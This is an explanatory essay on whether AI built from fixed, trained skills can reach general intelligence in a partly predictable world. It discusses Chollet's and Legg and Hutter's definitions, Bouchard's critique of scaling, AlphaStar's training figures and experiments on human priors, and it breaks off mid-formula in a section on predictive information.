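# Can skill-based AI reach general intelligence in a partly predictable world?

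## What do "skill" and "general intelligence" mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would be competent at about as wide a range of tasks as a person, or a wider one. Researchers disagree about what exactly would count as AGI. The AI built so far has come mostly from a skill-based approach, in which developers choose a task, such as playing chess or labelling photographs, program or train a system until it does the task well, and then move on to another. This has worked very well for individual tasks, but whether it can lead to general intelligence is in dispute.

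Sceptics say skill-based AI can't reach general intelligence, because the future will bring conditions that nobody made the skills for, and a system with only ready-made skills will then fail, however many it has. Others reply that a system may combine its skills or pick up new ones in use, so training on enough tasks could yield a system that copes with the unfamiliar. The dispute only makes sense in a partly predictable world, where the past gives some information about the future, so learning can help, but not enough to guarantee that ready-made skills will work.

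### Skills and fixed skills

A skill is the ability to do a specified kind of task to a given standard under given conditions. For example, "beats most club players at standard chess under tournament time limits" names a skill, but "plays chess" is too loose because it gives no standard or conditions. A fixed skill (some authors say "frozen") doesn't change after training, whatever the system encounters in use.

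Chess also shows how easily people assume that a skill implies broader ability. In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world. Suppose someone changed the rules, say by letting pawns move backwards. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that Kasparov would still be a formidable player after such a change, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Besides his skill at standard chess, Kasparov had an ability to adapt that his admirers took for granted. They would hardly have called him a good player if he had memorised replies to one opponent's favourite openings and played badly when the opponent tried something else.

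Skill at a task is strong evidence of general intelligence in a person but weak evidence of it in a program. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives an explanation that much of the later debate goes back to. People aren't born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can presumably learn many other things. A chess program plays well because engineers built the skill into it, so the intelligence it displays is theirs. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper of a written proof.

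AI developers mostly measure skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. The field relies on them because they are cheap to run and the same for everyone. But because the questions are fixed, a high score shows only that a system can answer those questions. How much practice on one set of tasks carries over to others is an empirical question, and much of the dispute depends on the answer. The University of Sydney (2026) compares what developers do with benchmarks to cramming for an exam, but it is too quick to claim that a student who crams builds some understanding while a model only gets better at that exam.

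The effects of a changing target are easiest to see when opponents cause the change. OpenAI Five, a system for playing the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Then OpenAI let the public play against it, and Chollet reports that within days, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. The opponents were playing differently under the same rules. Such a difference between the conditions a system is trained in and the conditions it is used in is called distribution shift. A human champion may also lose to a new trick once or twice, but a fixed skill keeps losing to it.

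### Three ways of building skills in

The oldest way to give a machine skills is to write them down as rules. According to Chollet, AI textbooks often left out learning altogether until the mid-1980s, because researchers expected to solve intelligence by encoding human skills as formal rules and knowledge as databases. For example, a chatbot made of if-then statements has an answer for each query its author thought of. Chollet also includes Deep Blue in this category, since its makers supplied all its chess knowledge.

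The alternative is to let a neural network find the rule from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this works. A network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the mistake smaller. After enough examples, the network can tell cats from dogs, though no one wrote down what distinguishes them. For a long time, people chose one task for each network and collected the data for it. OpenAI Five also had a single task, but its data came from playing the game. Chollet thinks the change from rules to data made less difference than it seems to. Either way, he says, a developer can "buy" as much skill at a known task as the budget allows, without making the system any better at handling what lies outside the task.

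Current language models are a third case, in which a single very large network learns many tasks. Developers train the network in two main stages. In pretraining, it receives text on the scale of the whole web, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Each error shifts the weights slightly. Since the text includes recipes, proofs, computer code and French, a network that predicts it well must learn something about each. *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet's textbook, describes the result as millions of small text-processing programs that a user's prompt can call up. Nobody drew up a list of these skills. The network acquires them by training on one task, so "adding skills task by task" describes this stage rather poorly.

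It fits the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), much better. In RL, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. An RL environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring, built for this kind of practice. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build such environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Somebody has to decide that spreadsheets are worth practising and pay for the practice. This stage has also come to matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to training after pretraining and to extra computation at the time of use, rather than to larger models.

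Patel quotes Beren Millidge, who calls the newest method a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era. Companies once paid experts to turn their thinking into code, and now they pay them for worked examples that the model learns to imitate. Millidge takes this effort as a sign that the models still lack the core of learning that an AGI would need. The comparison describes the labour well, but the conclusion is less secure, because a company might build in common skills simply to save every copy of the model from learning them separately. Patel grants this reply for browsers and other common tools, but not for skills specific to one firm or job.

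Developers normally leave a model's weights unchanged after training, so every user gets the same weights and no conversation alters them. People who call a model's skills fixed usually mean this, but fixed weights don't by themselves imply fixed skills. What a model does also depends on its input, which may include instructions, examples or a record of earlier attempts. Adapting to a task from such material is called in-context learning, and whether it counts as gaining a skill is one of the main points in dispute.

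### How far a skill stretches

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. It comes in degrees, and Chollet distinguishes four.

The lowest level of generalisation is none at all. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible position can play perfectly without generalising, because no position is new to it. The same is true of a sorting algorithm that has been proved correct.

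Local generalisation is the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind. A classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can sort new photographs, provided they resemble the old ones. Chollet calls such variations "known unknowns" because the developers knew that lighting and camera angle would vary, and the training data varied accordingly.

A system with broad generalisation can handle a whole category of tasks, including situations its makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee, a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The border with local generalisation is not sharp. For a car that has only driven in dry weather, snow could be a new case of a familiar kind of situation or a new kind altogether, because the definitions do not specify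 how broad a kind is.

Extreme generalisation is the open-ended ability to handle entirely new tasks, from any field within a wide range, that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 Chollet's only example was biological intelligence, that of humans and possibly some other species, and he placed the neural networks of the day at the local level. The textbook still places classic deep learning there, but it describes o3, a model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024, as the first to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, which is the capacity to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge.

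Chollet separates what is new to the system from what is new to both the system and its developers. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. A given puzzle might be new to the program, but Evans had studied such puzzles, worked out how to solve them and written the solution down as code, so in effect it was Evans who passed the test. Developers can do this just as well with training data as with code. If they know what a benchmark looks like, they can give a model any amount of practice on similar questions, and each question in the actual test will still be new to the model.

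The sceptics' argument concerns conditions that nobody foresaw, so success on questions that are new only to the model does little to answer it. Chollet thinks humans meet the stricter standard of handling unforeseen conditions. If evolution counts as the developer of the human mind, people handle things every day, such as linear algebra and piano-playing, that played no part in the mind's development.

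### Three definitions of general intelligence

For Legg and Hutter, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that takes everything observed and done so far and gives the next action. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count for more. Each extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth. Deep Blue does very well at chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue does badly nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below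 a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, then picks the best-looking action nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise. They offer the score as a definition, not a test, and no one can compute it exactly because no program can compute K in general.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills over some range of tasks, rather than as the level of skill it reaches. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the only one. He also relays a question from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about which real-world phenomenon the definition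 is supposed to capture. The question has some force as an objection to the word "intelligence", but it matters less for the dispute over fixed skills, where the phenomenon is clear enough, namely how a system fares with tasks it has no preparation for.

Patel's definition is the most practical. AGI is a system that can completely automate, say, 95% of knowledge work jobs, by any method. One could in principle check this, unlike Legg and Hutter's sum, but it is unclear which jobs count. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) lists a fixed set of tasks worth mastering among the things people assume when they judge language models by their intelligence. Patel's target is fixed if his figure refers to the jobs of a particular year, but if it refers to whatever jobs exist at the time, the system has to keep up as they change.

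A system with ten thousand fixed skills that together covered this year's office work, but that never learned anything more, would be an AGI by Patel's definition, at least until the work changed. By Chollet's definition it would have little or no general intelligence, because it never acquires new skills, and adding another ten thousand wouldn't help. Chollet's definition therefore rules out general intelligence from fixed skills alone, and the only remaining question is whether real systems are like this imaginary one. Under Patel's definition, the question is whether a fixed set of skills can automate people's jobs. Patel thinks no predefined set could automate even one, because the tasks differ from person to person and from day to day, but this is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

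Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the weights shrink so fast that their total is finite, so some finite set of environments accounts for nearly all of the score. Enough fixed skills could therefore, in principle, come close to the maximum. But the agent has to work out which environment it is in from what it observes, so the collection would need some way to use that evidence to choose a suitable skill, which is already a modest form of adaptation. This is also in the spirit of the definition. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter paper on the same measure, describes intelligence as dealing with a range of possibilities that no one can wholly anticipate.

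Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must do tasks straight away or learn to do them, and by how many tasks are in scope. They find none of the usual definitions satisfactory. They object to Legg and Hutter's because nothing with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. They object to Chollet's because it models generality on human intelligence, which they argue is not general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever but who plays poorly compared with computers. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that within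 real limits people can manage only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

That may well be true, but it isn't a serious problem. Legg and Hutter's measure is a scale, and an agent can score high on it without excelling at everything. Chollet says that general intelligence is a matter of degree and that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. The sceptics' argument also requires only limited generality. In that argument, general intelligence means the ability to become competent at a wide range of tasks, including ones that neither the system nor its makers prepared for. The word "become" makes this definition closer to Chollet's than to Patel's. The definition doesn't assume the sceptics' conclusion, because it leaves open how a system becomes competent, and combining old skills in a new way might be enough.

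## Why might fixed skills never add up to general intelligence?

Sceptics usually argue, in short, that no set of fixed skills, however large, is enough for general intelligence. They reason that a fixed skill works only near the conditions of its training, that the future will bring conditions that training did not cover, and that general intelligence requires competence under those conditions too.

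The conclusion doesn't follow yet. "Not covered" could mean merely that a condition differs in some way from everything in the training data. The future will certainly bring conditions like that, but many of them will be close enough to the training for a fixed skill to cope, as a classifier copes with a photograph of a cat it has never seen. To cause trouble, the new conditions have to be far from anything covered, which is a stronger claim about the world. The argument also jumps from one skill to many. Every skill in a set may fail by itself in a situation that two of them together could handle. With these gaps filled, the argument is longer:

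1. *Novelty:* However many skills developers train, the future will bring conditions that are not close to any the training covered.
2. *Narrowness:* A fixed skill works only under conditions close to those of its training.
3. *Separateness:* A set of fixed skills cannot handle a condition that none of its members can handle alone.
4. *Range:* General intelligence requires becoming competent under a good share of these new conditions.
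5. *Conclusion:* No set of fixed skills amounts to general intelligence.

Under the range premise, a general intelligence must handle a good share of the new conditions, but not all of them, because people couldn't do that either. The conclusion is about an abstract kind of system, so to apply it to the language models in use, a sceptic must also claim that a model whose weights no longer change has only fixed skills.

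The main replies disagree with the sceptics at different points. People who hope that a large enough collection of skills will cover whatever comes up deny the novelty premise. Patel defends that premise when he doubts that any predefined set of skills could automate even one job. Some researchers deny the narrowness premise because they expect broad training to extend skills far beyond the training data. The separateness premise is false if a model can combine known skills in new ways. Defining AGI by the jobs of a particular year removes the range premise, and in-context learning challenges the added premise about weights. People who want to build continual learners can accept the whole argument, since they propose to give up fixed skills.

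### Brittle experts

The suspicion that fixed skills never add up to general intelligence is older than AI. Chollet quotes Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that machines might do some things as well as people but would inevitably fail at others, which would reveal that they were not acting through understanding.

AI researchers ran into the problem with expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reproduced a specialist's judgement from hand-written rules. Some did very well inside their speciality but could fail abruptly just outside it, without any sign that something was wrong. Lenat liked to give the example of a medical program that receives a description of a rusty car and diagnoses measles. He and Feigenbaum argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) that the programs were brittle because they had nothing to fall back on. A person who meets something unexpected turns to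 more general knowledge, or to an analogy with some remote subject.

Lenat and Feigenbaum held nearly the opposite view to today's sceptics, since they thought that adding millions of items of knowledge would fix brittleness. Lenat's Cyc team spent decades entering common sense by hand, but the project didn't produce general intelligence. This is some evidence that accumulating knowledge isn't enough, though only for knowledge in the form of hand-written statements.

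Chollet argues that a machine can master a hard skill such as chess without gaining the general abilities that researchers hoped would come with it. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed what people need to play chess, including planning, several kinds of learning, and study from books. Many researchers assumed that a machine would need these abilities too. But in Chollet's view, a developer who wants only to win at chess will take any shortcut that works. General abilities can produce skill at chess, but he sees "no clear path from the specific to the general".

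### The price of a skill

Chollet uses a program that hardly learns at all to illustrate how little skill may reveal about intelligence. The program stores each situation it has seen with the right action, and when it meets a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one. Given unlimited data, it could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would not improve, because it would still only match each new situation to the nearest stored case. In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning was much like this program, and he mentioned that 30 million training situations had not been enough to teach a network to drive by imitation.

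A measure of intelligence therefore has to take account of what the skill cost. Chollet's formula does this as follows, with the subscripts trimmed:

I = Avg over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The average covers the tasks in the system's scope, which are those that it can learn and that the evaluator cares about. θ is the skill level at which a task counts as solved, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback the system goes through in training. The sum covers the curricula that bring the system up to θ, each weighted by its probability p(C), so a system that reaches θ only some of the time scores lower.

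The remaining terms use the same measure as Legg and Hutter's formula, the length of the shortest program that does a given job. Suppose the shortest program that solves some task to the required level is 1,000 bits long.

- P stands for priors, the fraction of those 1,000 bits that the system already has before training.
- E stands for experience. At each step of training, one counts the relevant information that is still new to the system, and E is the total, again as a fraction of 1,000 bits. A slow learner that needs the same lesson ten times has it counted ten times, so E can be greater than 1.
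- GD stands for generalisation difficulty. Take the system as it was before training, and add the shortest program that would have performed perfectly throughout training. GD is the fraction of the solution that is still missing.

Generalisation difficulty is the least intuitive of these, and Chollet illustrates it with a small example. A system has to label points on a line, and its training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". Roughly the shortest rule that fits both is "true if greater than zero". The system is then given −0.1, whose correct label is "true". The short rule gets this wrong because it discarded information from the training data that the new point required. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

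As an invented example, take two systems that reach the same skill at the 1,000-bit task, and let ω and θ be 1. System A's developers built in 900 of the bits, so P is 0.9, and training supplied the other 100, so E is 0.1. Because so much was built in, the simplest program that fits the training leaves only 50 bits missing, so GD is 0.05. System B started with 100 bits and got 900 from training, and the simplest program that fits its training leaves 500 bits missing.

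A: 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.05

B: 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5

A and B do equally well on a test of skill, but B scores ten times as high on this measure. Suppose instead that A's developers had relied on data. A starts with 100 bits, as B does, but practises on so many cases that again only 50 bits are left to generalise, and it learns so slowly that it needs each of the 900 bits eleven times. E is then 9.9, and A's score falls to 0.05 / 10, or 0.005.

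A skill that is complete from the start has a GD of zero, because no part of the solution is missing, so its score is also zero. The average over ten thousand such skills is still zero, which is why, as noted earlier, Chollet's definition rules out general intelligence from fixed skills alone. Someone who wants a machine that does useful work, and doesn't mind if Chollet calls it unintelligent, has no reason to care about this result. But his practical point should worry them, because developers can give a machine skill only at tasks they know about in advance.

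Nobody can compute this formula or Legg and Hutter's exactly, and Chollet offers his as a guide for research, not as the one true definition. His own approximation to it is ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test-taker must work out a rule from about three examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, raises the concern that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, not general intelligence. This is a fair objection to a test, but it doesn't weaken the point about bought skill, because a developer could buy aptitude for grid puzzles too.

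### Five reasons against scaling

The phrase "frozen skills" comes from Yarrow Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (November 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Its original title was "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence". Bouchard gives five reasons why scaling, which means training with more data and computing power, won't lead to AGI.

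The first obstacle is electricity. Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as companies already have would take five times the world's annual electricity generation, plus a million data centres. Second, models can't learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text, and Bouchard regards this as an unsolved research problem that extra computing power won't fix. Third, there are hardly any data for many skills. Psychotherapy sessions go unrecorded to protect privacy, businesspeople negotiate behind closed doors, and there may be no video online of an obscure factory tool in use.

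None of this has much to do with whether skills are fixed. A system that never stopped learning would also need electricity and data, and a system could lack a skill even if the world never changed.

The fourth reason is that fixed skills don't allow for adaptation. Bouchard argues that almost every occupation requires adapting to new situations from very little data, and that current systems can't do this. For example, when people say that a professional can play the video game StarCraft, they assume he could adapt to an opponent who tried something never seen before, even if he lost the first five games. The fifth reason is that models generalise badly even when data are plentiful and the task stays the same. As evidence, Bouchard says that language models had not yet produced one correct new idea in any field. This supports the narrowness premise, but it describes models at the time Bouchard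 wrote and may go out of date.

The electricity argument is the weakest of the five. In a comment on the post, someone from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, objected that nobody knows how much computing power AGI would take, and that better algorithms account for a good deal of recent progress. Ord's figure is an estimate of what it would take to continue one trend in one kind of training. If those resources aren't available, the trend will end, but we still won't know what researchers could do with the computing power they have.

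Bouchard also replied to an automated summary of the post, which had attributed the problem to static training data. Bouchard explained that the post's argument also covers systems that learn continually from new experience. Bouchard expects these to fail too, because they would need far too much of it. The main complaint is therefore about slow learning, which the new title fits better than the old one, and unfreezing the weights would not satisfy Bouchard. The argument depends mostly on data efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill.

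### How much practice did AlphaStar need?

Bouchard's evidence for slow learning is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft II, a game in which two players build economies and armies in real time and try to destroy each other. By Bouchard's account, AlphaStar played against itself for 60,000 years to reach Grandmaster, the game's top league. For comparison, Bouchard deliberately overestimates how much a human practices, assuming that a player turns professional at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth. That is about 23 years of practice (35 × 2/3). Dividing 60,000 by 23 gives the claim that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

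The 23 years belong to one person, so it matters whether the 60,000 belong to one agent. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) doesn't give a total in years, but it gives enough detail to estimate one. The researchers trained 12 agents side by side for 44 days: three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and nine others meant to find weaknesses. For each agent, the training system processed about 50,000 steps a second. A step lasted about 370 milliseconds of game time on average, so each second of training covered about 18,500 seconds of play, and 44 days covered about 2,200 years. However, the system used each stretch of play twice. If the 50,000 steps include the repeats, the new experience was half as much, about 1,100 years. As a check, each agent had 16,000 matches running at once, which at normal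 speed for 44 days gives 1,900 years.

An earlier version trained on less play. In January 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced that this version had beaten Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest players, by five games to nil, after each agent had experienced up to 200 years of play. Vinyals and Silver, two of the project's leaders, said online that 200 years came to about 10 million games. That version played only one race on one map, and it could see more of the map at once than a person can.

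The table compares these figures with Bouchard's 23 years and with the 3.3 years a more realistic professional might have played, at eight hours a day for ten years.

| Whose play | Years of play | Multiple of 23 years | Multiple of 3.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard's figure | 60,000 | 2,600 | 18,000 |
| All 12 agents, final version | 13,000–27,000 | 570–1,150 | 4,000–8,000 |
| One agent, final version | 1,100–2,200 | 50–95 | 330–670 |
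| One agent, January version | up to 200 | 9 | 60 |

So 60,000 years can't be the experience of a single agent, and it looks too high even as a total for all twelve. Each agent needed the others to play against to become so good, but that doesn't make the total the right thing to count. A human professional also learns from opponents, who learned from other opponents, and nobody adds their practice to his. If we compare individuals, the final AlphaStar needed perhaps several hundred times as much play as a real professional. This large gap supports Bouchard's premise, but it is well short of the advertised 2,500, even with a much lower estimate of the human's practice.

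The self-play figures also leave out AlphaStar's first stage of training, in which it imitated 971,000 recorded games between people. At about ten minutes a game, these add up to some 18 years of play, less than Bouchard allows the human. After this stage alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players, and the thousand years or more of self-play raised that to 99.8%. AlphaStar needed the imitation stage. In October 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second announcement under the same name, put the chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge at almost nil. In a simplified experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 418 for the game's built-in "very easy" opponent and 1,540 for the full method.

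Bouchard also argues that AlphaStar, whose StarCraft skills are fixed, may win a match of five games, but that in a match of a hundred games over a month, the human would find its weaknesses and turn the result around. This is plausible. Even after the final version had reached Grandmaster level, DeepMind quoted MaNa as saying that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. But nobody ran the long match. Vinyals and colleagues had AlphaStar play under anonymous accounts, and they state that their test did not directly measure how well it would stand up to repeated play by people trying to exploit it. The game's publisher also changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test, and instead of retraining AlphaStar, the researchers entered it only on the four maps, out of seven, that had stayed the same. The rules let human players choose four maps too, but a human professional would eventually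 have to learn the new ones, which AlphaStar could not have done without its developers.

### What people bring to a new game

A standard reply to comparisons like this one is that the human player started with relevant knowledge. Evolution equipped people to see objects and to expect others to have goals, and childhood taught them about ladders, keys and enemies. People may only seem to learn faster because they did most of their learning before playing the game.

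Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested this by removing familiar features from a video game. In the original game, which looks like many others, a small figure climbs ladders, jumps between platforms, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and opens a door. The researchers redrew the game in several versions but kept the layout, the shortest route and the reward the same. For each version they recruited 120 people online who had not played any other version, and told them only to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys.

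| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 minutes |
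| Objects hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All cues about objects removed | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key first and then to the door. In the version with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. When Dubey and colleagues removed all the cues about objects, players moved around almost at random and died 40 times on average, versus about three in the original. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The most general knowledge was also the most useful. Hiding the fact that there were distinct objects to explore hurt performance more than hiding what the objects were. Infants seem to acquire these kinds of knowledge in about the same order, starting with the most general, and have a basic notion of objects by two months.

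To check whether the redrawn games were harder simply because they look more cluttered, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller game to an RL agent that started with no knowledge of the world. Removing the meaning of the objects, the objects themselves or the clues to what one could climb made no significant difference to how long the agent took. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network was designed on the assumption that they do.

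Prior knowledge of objects accounts for a good part of the gap between people and RL agents in these games, but a large part remains. In a still simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent needed about 4 million, or roughly 1,300 times as many. When the game was redrawn to remove the familiar cues, people needed 6,500 and the agent needed about the same as before, so the ratio fell to about 600. In the main game, removing every cue about objects made people 11 times slower, but they still finished in 20 minutes. The RL agents of the time could not solve that game at all because it was too large.

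However, what is left over isn't necessarily a better way of learning, because the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a figure left. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely difficult themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Researchers can't remove everything an adult knows, so they can't measure how quickly an adult would learn without prior knowledge.

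Chollet argues that a fair comparison of two systems needs the same tasks, the same target level of skill and similar prior knowledge. He suggests allowing for what people are born knowing about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry, but not for inborn habits of learning, because those are part of the intelligence being measured. By these standards, AlphaStar's contest with a human professional was not fair, nor was the comparison between Dubey's players and an agent that started with no prior knowledge.

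The experiments don't refute the premise that machines need far more data than people, but they make it harder to use against a language model. AlphaStar and Dubey's agent are from 2018 and 2019, and each learned one game. A language model starts a new task after pretraining on much of the written record, which may serve some of the same purpose as a person's childhood. The ratio of machine to human data changes enormously depending on whether pretraining counts as prior knowledge or as practice, and the StarCraft figures don't show which is right. Supporters of the skill-based approach might therefore train a system on a great many tasks first, after which later ones should need less data.

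Prior knowledge can also hurt performance, for people as well as AI, when a new situation only looks like a familiar one. Dubey and colleagues made a game with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards. The 30 people who played it assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### From fixed weights to fixed skills

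Bouchard writes that a human professional is not a collection of "frozen weights instantiating frozen skills interacting with a frozen world". Here Bouchard assumes, without arguing for it, that frozen weights mean frozen skills.

A fixed program can still learn from experience. Legg and Hutter's crude learner, which looks up its best action in a table of past results, runs on code that never changes, but it gets better at whatever it is doing as the table fills up. A neural network with fixed weights can in principle do the same if it has somewhere to store what it has encountered and has learned in training how to use what it stores.

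AlphaStar had a little of this. Its network kept a memory of what it had observed and done since the start of the match, so it could respond to what its opponent was building even though its weights were fixed. But the memory was lost when the match ended, along with anything AlphaStar might have worked out about its opponent. This, more than the fixed weights themselves, is why a patient human could hope to beat it over repeated matches.

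Chollet's own framework allows for such cases. He distinguishes an intelligent system, which learns, from the skill program it produces for a particular task. The skill program is frozen, but it has a working memory and can adapt to new situations within its task. It cannot take on a different task, because that requires the system that produced it.

A language model with fixed weights could be classed either way. If its single task is continuing text, then everything it does in use is adaptation within that task. Its skill is then fixed, but so broad that the narrowness premise starts to look doubtful. If instead a new kind of puzzle, explained by a few examples in the prompt, counts as a new task, then each skill may be as narrow as the sceptics think, but a model that solves the puzzle has acquired a skill without any change in its weights. The sceptics can still be right if models fail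 at such puzzles, or solve only those that resemble their training. They would have to show this from what models do, because fixed weights alone don't establish it.

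## What does it mean for the future to be partly predictable?

The sceptics' novelty premise is that the future will bring conditions far from any that training covered. Its force depends on how predictable the world is. In a fully predictable world, developers could work out every situation a system will ever meet and store the right response to each in an enormous table. A system that used the table would never fail and would not need to learn. In a fully unpredictable world, the past would have no bearing on the future. Ready-made skills would be worthless, and so would learning, because whatever a system learned would no longer apply by the time it could use it.

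The argument against fixed skills works only if the world is partly predictable. Its premise that systems will face novel situations would be false in a fully predictable world. In a fully unpredictable one, fixed skills would fail, but so would people, and nothing could be generally intelligent. Hardly anyone doubts that our world is partly predictable, but a future can be partly predictable in several ways, which make different demands on a system.

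### Four kinds of surprise on the road

Some events in traffic happen by chance, with known odds. A driver can't tell whether the car in front will brake in the next second, but with enough records she could work out how often cars do. More data would improve her estimate, but even with a perfect one she wouldn't know which car will brake. She needs a safety margin, which a fixed skill can include. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning* (Wang, 2025) treats things that a system can only partly observe as a separate source of uncertainty. A child hidden behind a parked van would be an example, but a driver can also handle that with a safety margin if she knows roughly how often children run out.

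Other events are rare cases that already exist but are missing from the training data. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) mentions self-driving cars that falter when they see traffic lights on the back of a trailer, or a plastic bag blowing across the road. More data can fix this, but it may take an impractical amount. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare event and each happens once in a million kilometres on average. A car then meets one about every 1,000 kilometres. A million kilometres of recordings will include about 63% of the kinds, and five million will include more than 99%. Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each of which happens once in 100 million kilometres. The car still meets a rare event about every 1,000 kilometres, but a million kilometres of recordings now include only 1% of the kinds,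 so nearly every rare event will be new to it. How well more data works therefore depends on how many kinds of rare event there are, as well as on how often a car meets one.

Driving conditions also drift over time. Electric scooters multiply, cars get quieter, and drivers spend more time looking at screens. More recordings from past years don't help a system keep up with these changes and may make it worse, because a system trained on ten years of traffic learns an average that may not fit the current year. Either its developers have to keep retraining it on recent data, or it has to keep learning in use. Both are harder than learning from old data because recent data are always scarcer.

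Finally, some events are of a kind nobody had imagined. In July 2016, people playing the phone game Pokémon Go wandered through the streets, and sometimes into traffic, looking for imaginary creatures. A traffic engineer in 1990 could not have listed this as something to prepare for, and no amount of data recorded in 1990 would have included it. Data can help only once such an event has begun.

But an event can be new to the world without requiring a new skill. A car that brakes for pedestrians who aren't looking doesn't need to know why they aren't looking. An unforeseen event is dangerous when the right response differs from anything the system already does, so the Pokémon Go example alone doesn't support the novelty premise.

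A car's safest general response to an unfamiliar object is often to slow down. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a self-driving car that meets an object outside its training categories, such as a deer, should detect that the object is unfamiliar and slow down or stop. It should then create a new category for such objects and learn it from one or a few examples without forgetting the old categories. A car with fixed weights can at least detect the unfamiliar object and stop, which may be enough to prevent a crash, although stopping is a poor response on a motorway.

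Even noticing that an object is unfamiliar is difficult, because a classifier trained on a fixed list of categories tends to put an unknown object into one of them with great confidence. The simplest remedy is for the car to treat an object as unknown if the classifier gives no category a probability above some threshold. Developers can also train the classifier to assign low confidence to a collection of unrelated images, which helps it detect other unfamiliar things. But no collection can include everything unfamiliar, and Zhu and colleagues report that this training often makes it harder to detect the classifier's mistakes about familiar categories. Objects that closely resemble something familiar are the hardest to identify as unknown.

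### How much can a system learn from the past?

*Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) proposes a measure of how well the past predicts the future. This measure, called predictive information, is the average amount by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future. It is expressed in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

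I_pred = average of log₂ [ P(future | past) / P(future) ]

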